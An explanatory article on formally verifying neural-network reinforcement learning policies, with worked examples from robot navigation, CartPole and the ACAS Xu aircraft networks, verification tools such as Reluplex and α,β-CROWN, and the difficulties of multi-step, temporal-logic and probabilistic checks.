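# Verifying Neural-Network Reinforcement Learning Policies, and Using Explanations Where Verification Fails

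## What is a reinforcement learning policy, and when does it count as correct?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, a function that maps the current situation to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose coefficients are set by training, not by a programmer.

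Anyone can run such a network in one situation and see what it does, but it is much harder to establish what it does in all the others. This matters once the network steers a vehicle or cools a data centre. Verification means trying to prove mathematically that a policy meets a stated requirement. Often the proof would take too much computation, or nobody knows how to construct it. People then turn to explanations, which are pictures, graphs or sentences that help a person judge the policy.

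### A robot with seven distance sensors

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), for example, Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained policies to drive the Turtlebot 3, a small, cheap research robot on wheels, to a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, each measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to one metre. Each policy is a neural network that receives these seven distances and the direction and distance of the target. It passes the nine numbers through two layers of 16 units and produces a score for each of three actions: forward, left and right. Turning rotates the robot on the spot, so only going forward can cause a collision. The most important rule is that the robot must never go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead.

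By modern standards this network is tiny, with fewer than 500 adjustable coefficients.

The state is the situation the agent is in. The robot has only an observation, which is the part of the state that its sensors pick up. An obstacle between two sensor beams may be missing from the observation. Much of the literature uses "state" for both the state and the observation.

Amir and colleagues rewarded each step of the robot by a simple formula:

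reward = 3 × (old distance to target − new distance) − 0.001

The robot also earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for hitting something. The sum of the rewards over a run is called the return. Training algorithms usually look for the policy with the highest expected return. They usually also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that those rewards count for less.

The state-value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on. The action-value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If π stands for the policy, V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). With a wall ten centimetres ahead, the Q-value of "forward" should be close to −1, because the run ends in a crash, while "left" should have a much higher value if the way round is clear. Some agents choose the action with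 the highest Q-value. But a network's Q-values are estimates, and they are not guaranteed to be accurate for sensor readings unlike any in training.

### Why a high average reward is not correctness

Suppose for simplicity that there is no discounting. The distances in the robot's reward then cancel from one step to the next, and the whole run comes to

return = 3 × (starting distance − final distance) − 0.001 × (number of steps) ± 1

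Suppose a careful policy always reaches the target, while a hasty one takes three fewer steps on every run but crashes just short of the target in one run out of a thousand. A crash turns a +1 into a −1, which lowers the average return by 0.002 per run. The saved steps raise it by about 0.003 per run. The hasty policy therefore has the higher average return, and a training algorithm that perfectly maximizes average return would select it. A heavier penalty for crashing could reverse this ranking, but the hasty policy would again have the higher return if its crashes were rare enough.

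An average return weights states by how often they occur, but a property, meaning a precise statement of what the policy must always or never do, applies equally to every state it covers. "Never go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead" covers every sensor reading in a certain set, and the policy violates it by going forward on even one of them. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) makes the same point about factories, where an algorithm "needs to work on every robot, not just on average".

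A policy with a high average reward may still fail verification, even when the reward itself measures safety. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested policies on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the policy must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The policy earns one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so a higher reward means it stayed safe for longer. They picked six policies that had averaged at least 490 of 500 possible points over 30 runs, then tried to prove that each would stay safe for 200 steps from every permitted starting state. None passed, and for one policy the proof reached only step 27.

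These policies were decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the state), not neural networks. A failed proof does not establish that a policy is unsafe, because the verifier works with an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot. It may therefore report a danger that does not exist. But for two of the six, König and colleagues found actual runs that failed. One of the two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of a thousand runs has about a one in 8,000 chance of showing any failure, and an even chance would require close to six million runs.

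Whether one failure in eight million starts is a problem depends on how much harm a failure does, how often the system starts, and whether real starting states resemble the sampled ones. The last factor is easy to overlook, but the failure rate depends on the sampling scheme as much as on the policy.

Failures were much easier to find with the Turtlebot. Amir and colleagues kept 780 trained policies, all with a success rate of at least 96% during training, so that measure gave no reason to prefer one to another. For 752 of them, a verifier found at least one sensor reading at which the robot drives into an obstacle although it could have turned away. Only two of the 780 passed both this check and three more about getting stuck. These counts do not measure how often the robots would crash, since a single reading was enough to disqualify a policy and some of the readings may be rare in a real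 room. The team also ran policies that had failed the check on a physical robot and saw the unwanted behaviour there, so the faults were not just artefacts of the mathematics.

### Three kinds of property

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) groups the properties that researchers verify into safety, robustness and reachability. For the robot, reachability means getting to its target.

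A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For a single decision, it could require that the robot's policy never choose "forward" when the front beam detects an obstacle within one step's reach and the other beams detect free space. For a whole journey, it could require that the robot never collide with anything while following the policy from any starting position in a given set. The journey version is much harder to prove because each action changes what the sensors detect next.

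Robustness means that small disturbances do not change the decision. If the robot turns left at some reading, it should also turn left at every reading whose distances differ from that one by, say, two centimetres or less, the kind of error a cheap sensor makes. A robust policy can still make bad decisions, such as driving into the wall under every disturbance. Robustness and safety properties can coincide, as Marzari and colleagues note, when the requirement is that no reading close to a known dangerous one leads to the unsafe action.

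A goal-reaching property requires the robot to reach its target within some number of steps from every starting position in a set. Unlike a safety property, which must hold at every step of every run, it needs to be satisfied at only one step of each run. Without a map, Amir and colleagues could not state this property exactly, so they used a weaker one, that the robot never turns on the spot forever. If the robot turns left and then right, it faces the same way as before and its sensors measure the same distances, so a network that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat the two turns forever. All 260 policies from one of the three training algorithms had a sensor reading that starts such a loop.

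A robot that never moves satisfies every rule against collisions, so safety properties are of little use without a requirement to make progress. The two policies that passed all six checks still behaved differently. One required twice as much distance to the obstacle as the other before moving forward.

A policy is correct only with respect to a specification, which is a written set of properties. How a property is worded can determine whether a policy counts as correct. For example, all six CartPole policies pass if the property covers only the first ten steps, the horizon an earlier group used for its proofs.

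### Testing, verification and explanation

Testing means running the policy on a sample of cases. If a test finds a failure, an engineer can replay it and look for the cause. If no failure turns up, the tester learns only that failures are probably rare under that way of sampling. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are so inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures that they can create a false sense of safety. The paper proposes adversarial testing, which deliberately searches for failures. This helps, but a search can still miss some. Amir and colleagues compared their verifier with a search that follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation. The verifier found 2,126 violations of the collision properties, while the search found 1,421 and missed the remaining third.

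Verification covers every case of a stated property. It returns either a proof that the property holds or, if the method is exact, a counterexample, which here is a specific sensor reading at which the robot goes forward into the obstacle. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Mapless Navigation* (2023) studies a similar navigation task. Its method estimates violations from samples during training, then verifies the trained policy by exhaustively searching all the cases the properties describe. Verification can also time out. Almost a tenth of the queries about the Turtlebot reached a twelve-hour limit without a verdict.

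Explanation differs from verification because its output is meant for a person. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether the explanation is meant to cover a single action, a particular stretch of behaviour or the whole policy.

A local explanation concerns one decision in one state, such as a robot's decision to turn left. It may identify the sensor readings that most influenced the decision, or give the smallest change in those readings that would have led to a different action.

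A policy summary is a short account of the policy's overall behaviour, such as a few video clips, a graph or some lines of text. Someone who has studied the summary should be able to predict roughly what the robot will do, including in situations it leaves out.

Both of them give a person an impression, perhaps that the robot seems to pay less attention to obstacles on its right, but neither determines whether the policy is correct. The impression may be true and important, or it may come from the choice of clips. To find out, somebody has to test the policy on obstacles to the right, or state the suspicion as a property and check it with a verifier.

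### Why people ask for explanations

Some researchers have offered explanations in response to the lack of proofs. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) observe that the inability to verify neural-network agents limits their use. They point out that a trained agent comes with a policy and a value function, but with no plan and no account of what its actions will lead to, so a human operator has to "blindly trust" it. The explanations available at the time dealt with one state at a time. A supervisor who knows which sensor mattered for one left turn still cannot predict where the robot will be ten steps later, and Topin and Veloso judged such explanations insufficient for deciding whether to trust the system. They therefore proposed summarising the whole policy as a graph that groups together the states in which the agent behaves alike.

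Their paper also shows how easily the standard for verification can be lowered. In one example, the graph matches the known rules of a small manufacturing task, and they write that this match would let an operator verify that the agent behaves as expected. Here, "verify" means that a person looks at a diagram and finds it sensible. That can be useful, but it is not the proof whose absence motivated the work, and the graph comes from a sample of observed transitions. A user study was still under way, so no one had yet measured how well people judge a policy with the graph's help.

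Operators have their own reasons for wanting explanations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list explainability among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. They write that the people who own and run a system need reassurance about the controller's intentions and insight into its failures. This need is most pressing when the policy has found an unexpected way of doing the job, or when someone must trace the cause of a failure. Reassurance and insight can conflict, because an explanation that reassures the operator of a faulty policy leaves the system less safe.

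The same paper points out that in many real systems people take the safety constraints for granted, and neither the operator nor the product manager ever specifies them. Better proof methods would not solve this, because a verifier can only check a property that someone has written down. Someone who watches the robot scrape along the left-hand wall in clip after clip might still notice that something is wrong, and could then write the missing property.

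## How is one decision of the network checked, and why does the cost grow so fast?

The easiest properties to check concern one decision at a time. Step-wise verification checks the network alone and ignores what happens after the action. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and the set Y of outputs that the property forbids, the verifier must decide whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. Any such x is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

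For the Turtlebot's rule against driving into obstacles, X contains the sensor readings that the rule covers, and Y contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score. Both sets are simple to describe, since X is usually a box (a lower and an upper limit for each input) and Y is a handful of inequalities between scores. The check is difficult because of the network that computes the scores from the inputs.

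### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this literature are built from ReLUs, or rectified linear units. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of earlier values and outputs max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and outputs z, and inactive when z is negative and outputs 0.

Imagine a robot with a single input x between 0 and 1 and two actions, "forward" and "turn". Suppose that the score of "forward" minus the score of "turn" is

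d = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.25) − 0.5

The robot goes forward if d is zero or more, so the property holds only if d is negative for every x in the range. Tests give d = −0.5 at x = 0 and d = −0.25 at x = 1, but they don't prove that d is negative for every other x in the range.

A crude way to cover all the inputs at once is to compute a range for each part of the formula. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.25) lies between 0 and 0.75, so the upper bound on d is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. An over-approximation of the outputs proves safety if it does not overlap Y. This one does overlap Y, so the result is inconclusive. In fact d never reaches 0.5, because the first ReLU outputs 1 only at x = 1, while the second outputs 0 only for x up to 0.25. The bound is too high because the interval calculation treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs.

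Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. The first ReLU is active throughout, because x is never negative. The second is undecided, so consider each possibility:

- If the second ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0.25, and d = x − 0.5, which is at most −0.25.
- If it is active, d = x − (x − 0.25) − 0.5 = −0.25.

The result is below zero in both cases, so this is a complete proof that the robot never goes forward. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which lets the two x's cancel in the active case. Plain intervals would still give 0.5 there.

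### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so n of them can produce 2^n cases. The Turtlebot's network has 32 hidden units, which could produce about 4.3 billion cases. A network with 300 could produce about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to check.

Many of these combinations never occur. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) gives an example with two inputs and one layer of eight ReLUs. That gives 256 combinations to consider, but the layer divides the square of inputs into only 16 regions. Each ReLU switches on or off at a straight line, and eight lines can cut a plane into at most 37 pieces. With more inputs, a larger share of the combinations can occur. For the Turtlebot's nine inputs, a first layer of 16 ReLUs could produce up to 50,643 of its 65,536 combinations, and the second layer can divide each of those regions further.

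The size of X also matters, because a ReLU is undecided only if its input can be positive at some points in X and negative at others. In the example above, restricting x to between 0.5 and 1 would leave nothing to split. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on a network that advises aircraft. Proving that its advice near one input stays the same when every input value shifts by up to 0.01 took 6 seconds. For the same network, allowing shifts of up to 0.05 raised the time to 1,331 seconds, and allowing up to 0.1 raised it to 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

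### Why no clever shortcut is likely

Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve a large family of well-known problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Their proof starts from one of these puzzles, called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A ReLU network can imitate such a list. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

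y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network outputs the sum of the y's. With m clauses, this sum reaches m only if every clause is satisfied, so a verifier that can determine whether any input makes the output reach m can also solve the puzzle.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. Katz and colleagues print a component meant to exclude these values, but it lets an input of 0.5 through. The theorem still holds, because the component can be replaced with an extra output x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is required to be 0. For inputs from 0 to 1, this output is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

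The hardness theorem concerns the worst case. A network built to encode a hard puzzle may be much harder to verify than a trained one, so the theorem does not rule out methods that are usually fast. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but no comparably short check is known for confirming that none exists.

### Solvers that search for a counterexample

Some verification tools search for values that satisfy a list of constraints. For the small robot, the list would contain the formula for d, the limits on x and the condition d ≥ 0, which is the opposite of what the engineer wants. If the solver finds a solution, its value of x is a counterexample. If it reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, the property holds.

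General solvers for such lists, known as SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything in a network except its activation functions translates into linear constraints, which standard algorithms handle easily. But each ReLU adds an either-or condition, and the solver may have to try all the combinations. Mixed-integer solvers have the same problem, because they give each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and then branch on its value.

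Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm delays this branching as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that starts from a guess and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex stores the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with two ReLUs whose output equals its input. The algorithm searches for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0. The algorithm first raises the output to 0.5, which breaks the equation linking the output to the ReLUs, so it raises the "after" value of one ReLU to 0.5. That value no longer matches the ReLU's "before" value, so the algorithm raises the "before" value too, then adjusts the network's input to match. After a last correction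 to the other ReLU, everything is consistent and the answer is x = 0.5, found without splitting on either ReLU. In larger problems, the algorithm splits on a ReLU only after trying to repair it five times.

### Solvers that bound the output

Another family of methods also computes a range that contains all the outputs, but more carefully than the interval calculation did. These methods are sound, meaning that they never declare a faulty policy safe. They are not necessarily complete; a complete method always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. Intervals alone are sound but incomplete, so the calculation could not reach a verdict at 0.5.

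A better method, linear bound propagation, keeps track of how each value depends on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, one below and one above, and combines them into a linear bound for the whole network. In the first example, ReLU(x − 0.25) appears with a minus sign, so an upper bound on d needs a line that lies below this ReLU. Any line a(x − 0.25) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do, which gives

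d ≤ x − a(x − 0.25) − 0.5

With a = 0, the bound is 0.5 again. With a = 1, the x's cancel and the bound is −0.25, so the method proves the property without splitting. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to slopes like a, which the verifier adjusts to make the bound as tight as possible.

It takes only one more neuron to defeat this. Consider

d = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.3

The true maximum is −0.05, at x = 0.25, but the best bound that one pair of lines per ReLU can give is 0.075. The verifier therefore splits on the second ReLU. If that ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0.25, so the third is inactive too and d = x − 0.3, which is at most −0.05. If the second ReLU is active, x lies between 0.25 and 1, and the lines around the third ReLU fit more closely over this shorter range, which lowers the bound to −0.05 here too. The verifier needed only two cases, although two undecided ReLUs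 allow four combinations.

The strongest current tools use this procedure, which is called branch and bound. The program bounds the output and stops if the bound is enough to decide the question. Otherwise, it splits either a ReLU or the range of an input and repeats. The worst-case running time is still exponential. In practice, a good bound rules out large groups of cases at once, and the remaining cases are independent, so a graphics processor can work on them in parallel. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously, and they attribute the poor scaling of SMT and mixed-integer solvers partly to their inability to use such hardware. Li and colleagues develop α,β-CROWN, but independent comparisons support the same conclusion.

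Splitting also restores completeness if the program continues until every ReLU is settled. The literature is not always consistent about which tools are complete. Marzari and colleagues list nnenum and PyRAT as sound only, while the developers of both tools describe them as complete for ReLU networks.

### Ten properties of an aircraft system

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table that listed the best advice for each situation, but its size of over two gigabytes raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified flight hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. The networks learned by imitating the table rather than through reinforcement learning, but like a reinforcement learning policy, they map situations to actions.

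Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruding aircraft, the direction in which the intruder is flying, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The network advises the option with the lowest score.

Earlier specialised tools had handled only much smaller networks, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing general solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, allowing four hours per query. All eight queries had solutions. Two of the four SMT solvers found none, and the other two found two each. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the rest, apparently whenever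 it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

The next tests covered ten properties that engineers might care about. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under slightly different conditions. Reluplex proved both for all 42 relevant networks, averaging about 11 minutes per network for one property and 5 minutes for the other. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex succeeded on 41 of 45 networks for this property, taking about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. The proof for one network took 50 hours.

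Reluplex needed far fewer splits than the worst case. It never nested them anywhere near 300 deep, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the rest. Even so, the 110-hour batch required 1.5 million splits.

Two of the ten properties produced counterexamples. One stated that a network should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The developers considered this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the property. The other property failed because of a real discrepancy between a network and the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

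None of these results proves that two aircraft will not collide, because each covers a single piece of advice and not the flight that follows. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, so its proofs are not quite strict guarantees.

### What the tools can do now

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had 25 sets of problems and seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN came first. NeuralSAT, which combines an SMT-style search with bounding, came second, and PyRAT third.

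ACAS Xu was among the problems, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The original times ranged from seconds to days. The organisers chose the limit to fit the whole set into six hours, so the limit does not show that every query has become easy. But checking these networks has become routine enough for commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example included with MATLAB, a widely used engineering package, since the first 2026 release.

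In 2021, Amir, Schapira and Katz wrote in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no existing tool could verify industrial networks with millions of parameters. The 2025 competition included image classifiers of that size, the largest with 138 million parameters. Some queries about the largest one let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with little room to switch. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows the size of the input set. Architecture also affects difficulty. The competition's vision transformers, which belong to the family of networks behind modern language models, had only two or three layers because the proposers had shrunk them, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly.

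Marzari and colleagues compared current tools for verifying reinforcement learning policies on fully connected ReLU networks trained for four tasks, including CartPole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Each query was about whether sensor noise could change a single decision. The tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but not on the other tasks. As the number of queries grew, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers.

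Verifiers are programs and have bugs. A tool in the competition gets 10 points for a correct verdict, 0 for a timeout and −150 for a wrong verdict, so one wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, they accept the violation only if it comes with an input that produces it. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error goes undetected.

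Two sets of problems in the 2025 competition address this gap. In SoundnessBench, every property is false, and its designers hid the counterexamples from ordinary search methods, so a verifier that claims to prove one of the properties probably has a bug. SAT ReLU contains a hundred random 3-SAT puzzles that its designer translated into networks, much as the hardness proof does. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the designer knows which, so a verifier's answers can be checked.

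### Listing every unsafe input

An engineer can tell from a single counterexample that the policy has a fault, but not whether the fault affects one sensor reading or most of the readings the robot will meet. Suppose the last number in the first example were 0.1 instead of 0.5. The robot would then go forward for any x from 0.1 to 1, which is nine tenths of the range, but a verifier that stops at its first counterexample might return only x = 0.7. Enumeration means computing the entire set of unsafe inputs. An engineer can use this set to collect training data where the policy fails, or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

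Listing every unsafe input is harder still. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, the inputs that bring the output up to m are exactly the puzzle's solutions, so a complete list would also give the number of solutions. Counting solutions can be difficult even when finding one is easy. If each clause has only two terms, a computer can quickly decide whether a solution exists, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all. Problems at least as hard as such counting are called #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"), and Marzari and colleagues note that exact enumeration of unsafe inputs is one of them.

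The practical alternative is to find most of the unsafe region. Marzari and colleagues give figures for several methods, including these for VCAS, which advises aircraft to climb or descend, and for Dubin's rejoin, in which one aircraft has to join another in formation:

| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
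| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP works with bounds, while the two ProVe methods rely partly on sampling and give only probabilistic guarantees. On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster than exact enumeration. Finding nine tenths of the unsafe region in a third of a second is very useful to an engineer who wants to know where to retrain a policy, but it cannot prove the policy safe, because the policy does something forbidden at every input in the missing tenth.

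## Why is it harder to check a policy that acts over many steps?

A policy can make the right decision too late for it to help. Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall, and each step of braking lowers its speed by one metre per step. If it is moving at 5 metres per step, it travels another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres and stops in time. At 6 metres per step, it needs 15 metres and hits the wall. A policy can follow the rule "always brake within 12 metres of a wall" at every input, and so pass a step-wise check, but still crash the car because it sped up earlier, where the rule did not apply.

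Closed-loop verification means proving that no trajectory from a given set of starting states violates a property. The policy π and the environment E form a loop, in which each action changes the state that the policy sees next:

s_{t+1} = E(s_t, π(s_t))

The proof may cover every step t or only the steps up to a fixed horizon.

Closed-loop verification needs a model of E, whereas step-wise verification of the Turtlebot needed no description of the room, the wheels or the motors. A closed-loop proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

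A rule for single decisions that takes the car's speed into account still requires solving the closed-loop problem, because an engineer must work out where braking would lead to choose the right speed limit for each distance. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call the states from which a failure is unavoidable the "losing set" and note that computing it exactly can be intractable. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can compute it in every case.

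### How small errors grow

The most direct method, reachable-set propagation, works forwards from the starting states. The verifier bounds the actions the network can choose in the current set of states, then bounds the states those actions can lead to, and repeats. Each bound is an over-approximation, so the next step usually starts from a set that is already too large.

Let p be a robot's position in a corridor, with 0 in the middle. At each step the robot moves by u, so its new position is p + u. Its policy is u = −0.5p, which takes it halfway back to the middle. If the robot can start anywhere in [−1, 1], the true range of its possible positions halves at each step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of the middle.

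Now suppose the verifier bounds u separately from p. Since u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], it concludes that p + u lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This range includes the case where a robot at the far right moves further right, which never happens under this policy. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so after ten steps it is about 58 times as wide as the starting range and 59,049 times as wide as the true range. If the corridor had walls at −2 and 2, the verifier would warn of a collision after two steps.

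A better verifier tracks how u depends on p. Suppose it can show only that u is within 0.05 of −0.5p. If the robot is within r of the middle, it will be within 0.5r + 0.05 of it one step later. From r = 1 this gives 0.55, then 0.325, and the values settle towards 0.1. The bound stays small because the policy's correction halves it at each step, while the verifier's error adds only 0.05. The first step alone proves that the robot never leaves the starting range, however long it runs, because [−0.55, 0.55] lies inside [−1, 1]. If the policy instead held the robot in place, the same verifier error would make the bound grow by 0.05 at every step without limit, so the difficulty depends on the system as well as the verifier.

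Verifiers also reduce the error by splitting the states into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of variables. Cutting each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 pieces for two variables and a trillion for six. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how an earlier group used forward propagation to prove the safety of Horizontal CAS, a simplified relative of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. That proof took 227 hours of processor time and 74 million pieces, even with the speeds of both aircraft fixed.

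### Requirements about order and repetition

"Never hit a wall" can be checked one moment at a time, but other requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to each of two offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. In temporal logic, this becomes:

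- always eventually (office 1), and always eventually (office 2)
- always (if the conference room is busy, not in the conference room)
- eventually (break room)

"Always eventually" means that at every moment, another visit still lies ahead.

To check such a formula, a program called a model checker first translates it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the requirement the robot has met so far in a run. The automaton for the two offices has three states. The model checker then explores every combination of robot position and automaton state, so 1,000 positions become up to 3,000 combinations.

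The number of combinations of robot position and automaton state can grow quickly. If the robot must complete 20 errands in any order, the automaton has to record which ones it has completed, which takes 2^20 states, or about a million. With 1,000 positions, this gives about a billion combinations. Marzari and colleagues conclude that this growth, known as state explosion, makes formally verifying temporal logic properties intractable for policies with many state variables or long horizons.

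### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. An unsafe action may keep a tiny probability everywhere, so a proof that the policy never fails may be impossible. Probabilistic model checking asks how likely a failure is instead. Let F_k(s) be the probability of a failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise,

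F_k(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × F_{k−1}(E(s, a))

This formula is easy to evaluate for a handful of states, but a continuous system has infinitely many. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore groups the states into regions. For each region, a mixed-integer solver helps to find lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action. The program then computes the highest failure probability that these bounds allow, which is never below the true failure probability. The method assumes that the policy observes the full state and that the environment responds predictably, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

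The tested networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Within a three-hour limit, verification could typically cover 20 steps of a game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing, 7 steps of one car following another, and 6 steps of balancing a pendulum.

The shape of the regions greatly affected the bounds. For the bouncing ball with a wide range of starting states, rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 63% on the failure probability. Octagonal regions gave 0% for the same policy with nearly the same amount of computation, so the whole 63% came from over-approximation. The best bound for the car was 3.1%, which may also be far above the true risk. Small errors in probabilities compound over many steps, as errors in position do. If an unsafe action has a true probability of 0.1% per step but the verifier can only bound it at 2%, the bound on the risk over seven steps is 13%, while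 the true risk is 0.7%.

### Searching for short failures

Bounded model checking looks for failures within a fixed number of steps, k. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) introduced whiRL, a tool that makes k copies of the network, one for each step. It adds constraints linking each copy's input to the previous copy's output, then passes the combined network to an ordinary step-wise verifier. If the original network has n ReLUs, the worst case rises from 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to 2^(kn).

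whiRL was applied to three systems with fairly small networks. Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve selects the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster. Aurora's network has only 48 ReLUs, but a ten-step query contains 480.

| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Under excellent network conditions, the sending rate does not stay the same forever | No violation found up to 10 steps |
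| Aurora | Under excellent conditions, it eventually raises the rate | Violated |
| Aurora | After heavy data loss with short delays, it lowers the rate at once | Violated |
| Aurora | If such losses persist, it eventually lowers the rate | No violation up to 8 steps; 24-hour timeout at 9 |
| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, it eventually leaves the lowest resolution | Violated at every length tested, from 2 to 8 steps |
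| Pensieve | If downloads are slow, it eventually leaves the higher resolutions | No violation up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | It starts waiting jobs when there is room (two versions) | One proved, one violated |
| DeepRM | It starts no job when the cluster is full (two versions) | Both violated |

A run that violates an "eventually" property has to go on forever without the desired event. Eliyahu and colleagues search for such runs by looking for loops, in which the system returns to an earlier state before the event has happened. whiRL found a two-step loop of this kind for Aurora, which lowered its sending rate to the minimum and stayed there although the connection was excellent. Pensieve can never return to an earlier state because its input includes the number of video segments left, so whiRL checked a fixed number of steps instead. In the longest counterexample, Pensieve kept choosing the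 lowest resolution for a 36-second video on a fast connection. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward penalised interruptions too heavily compared with poor picture quality.

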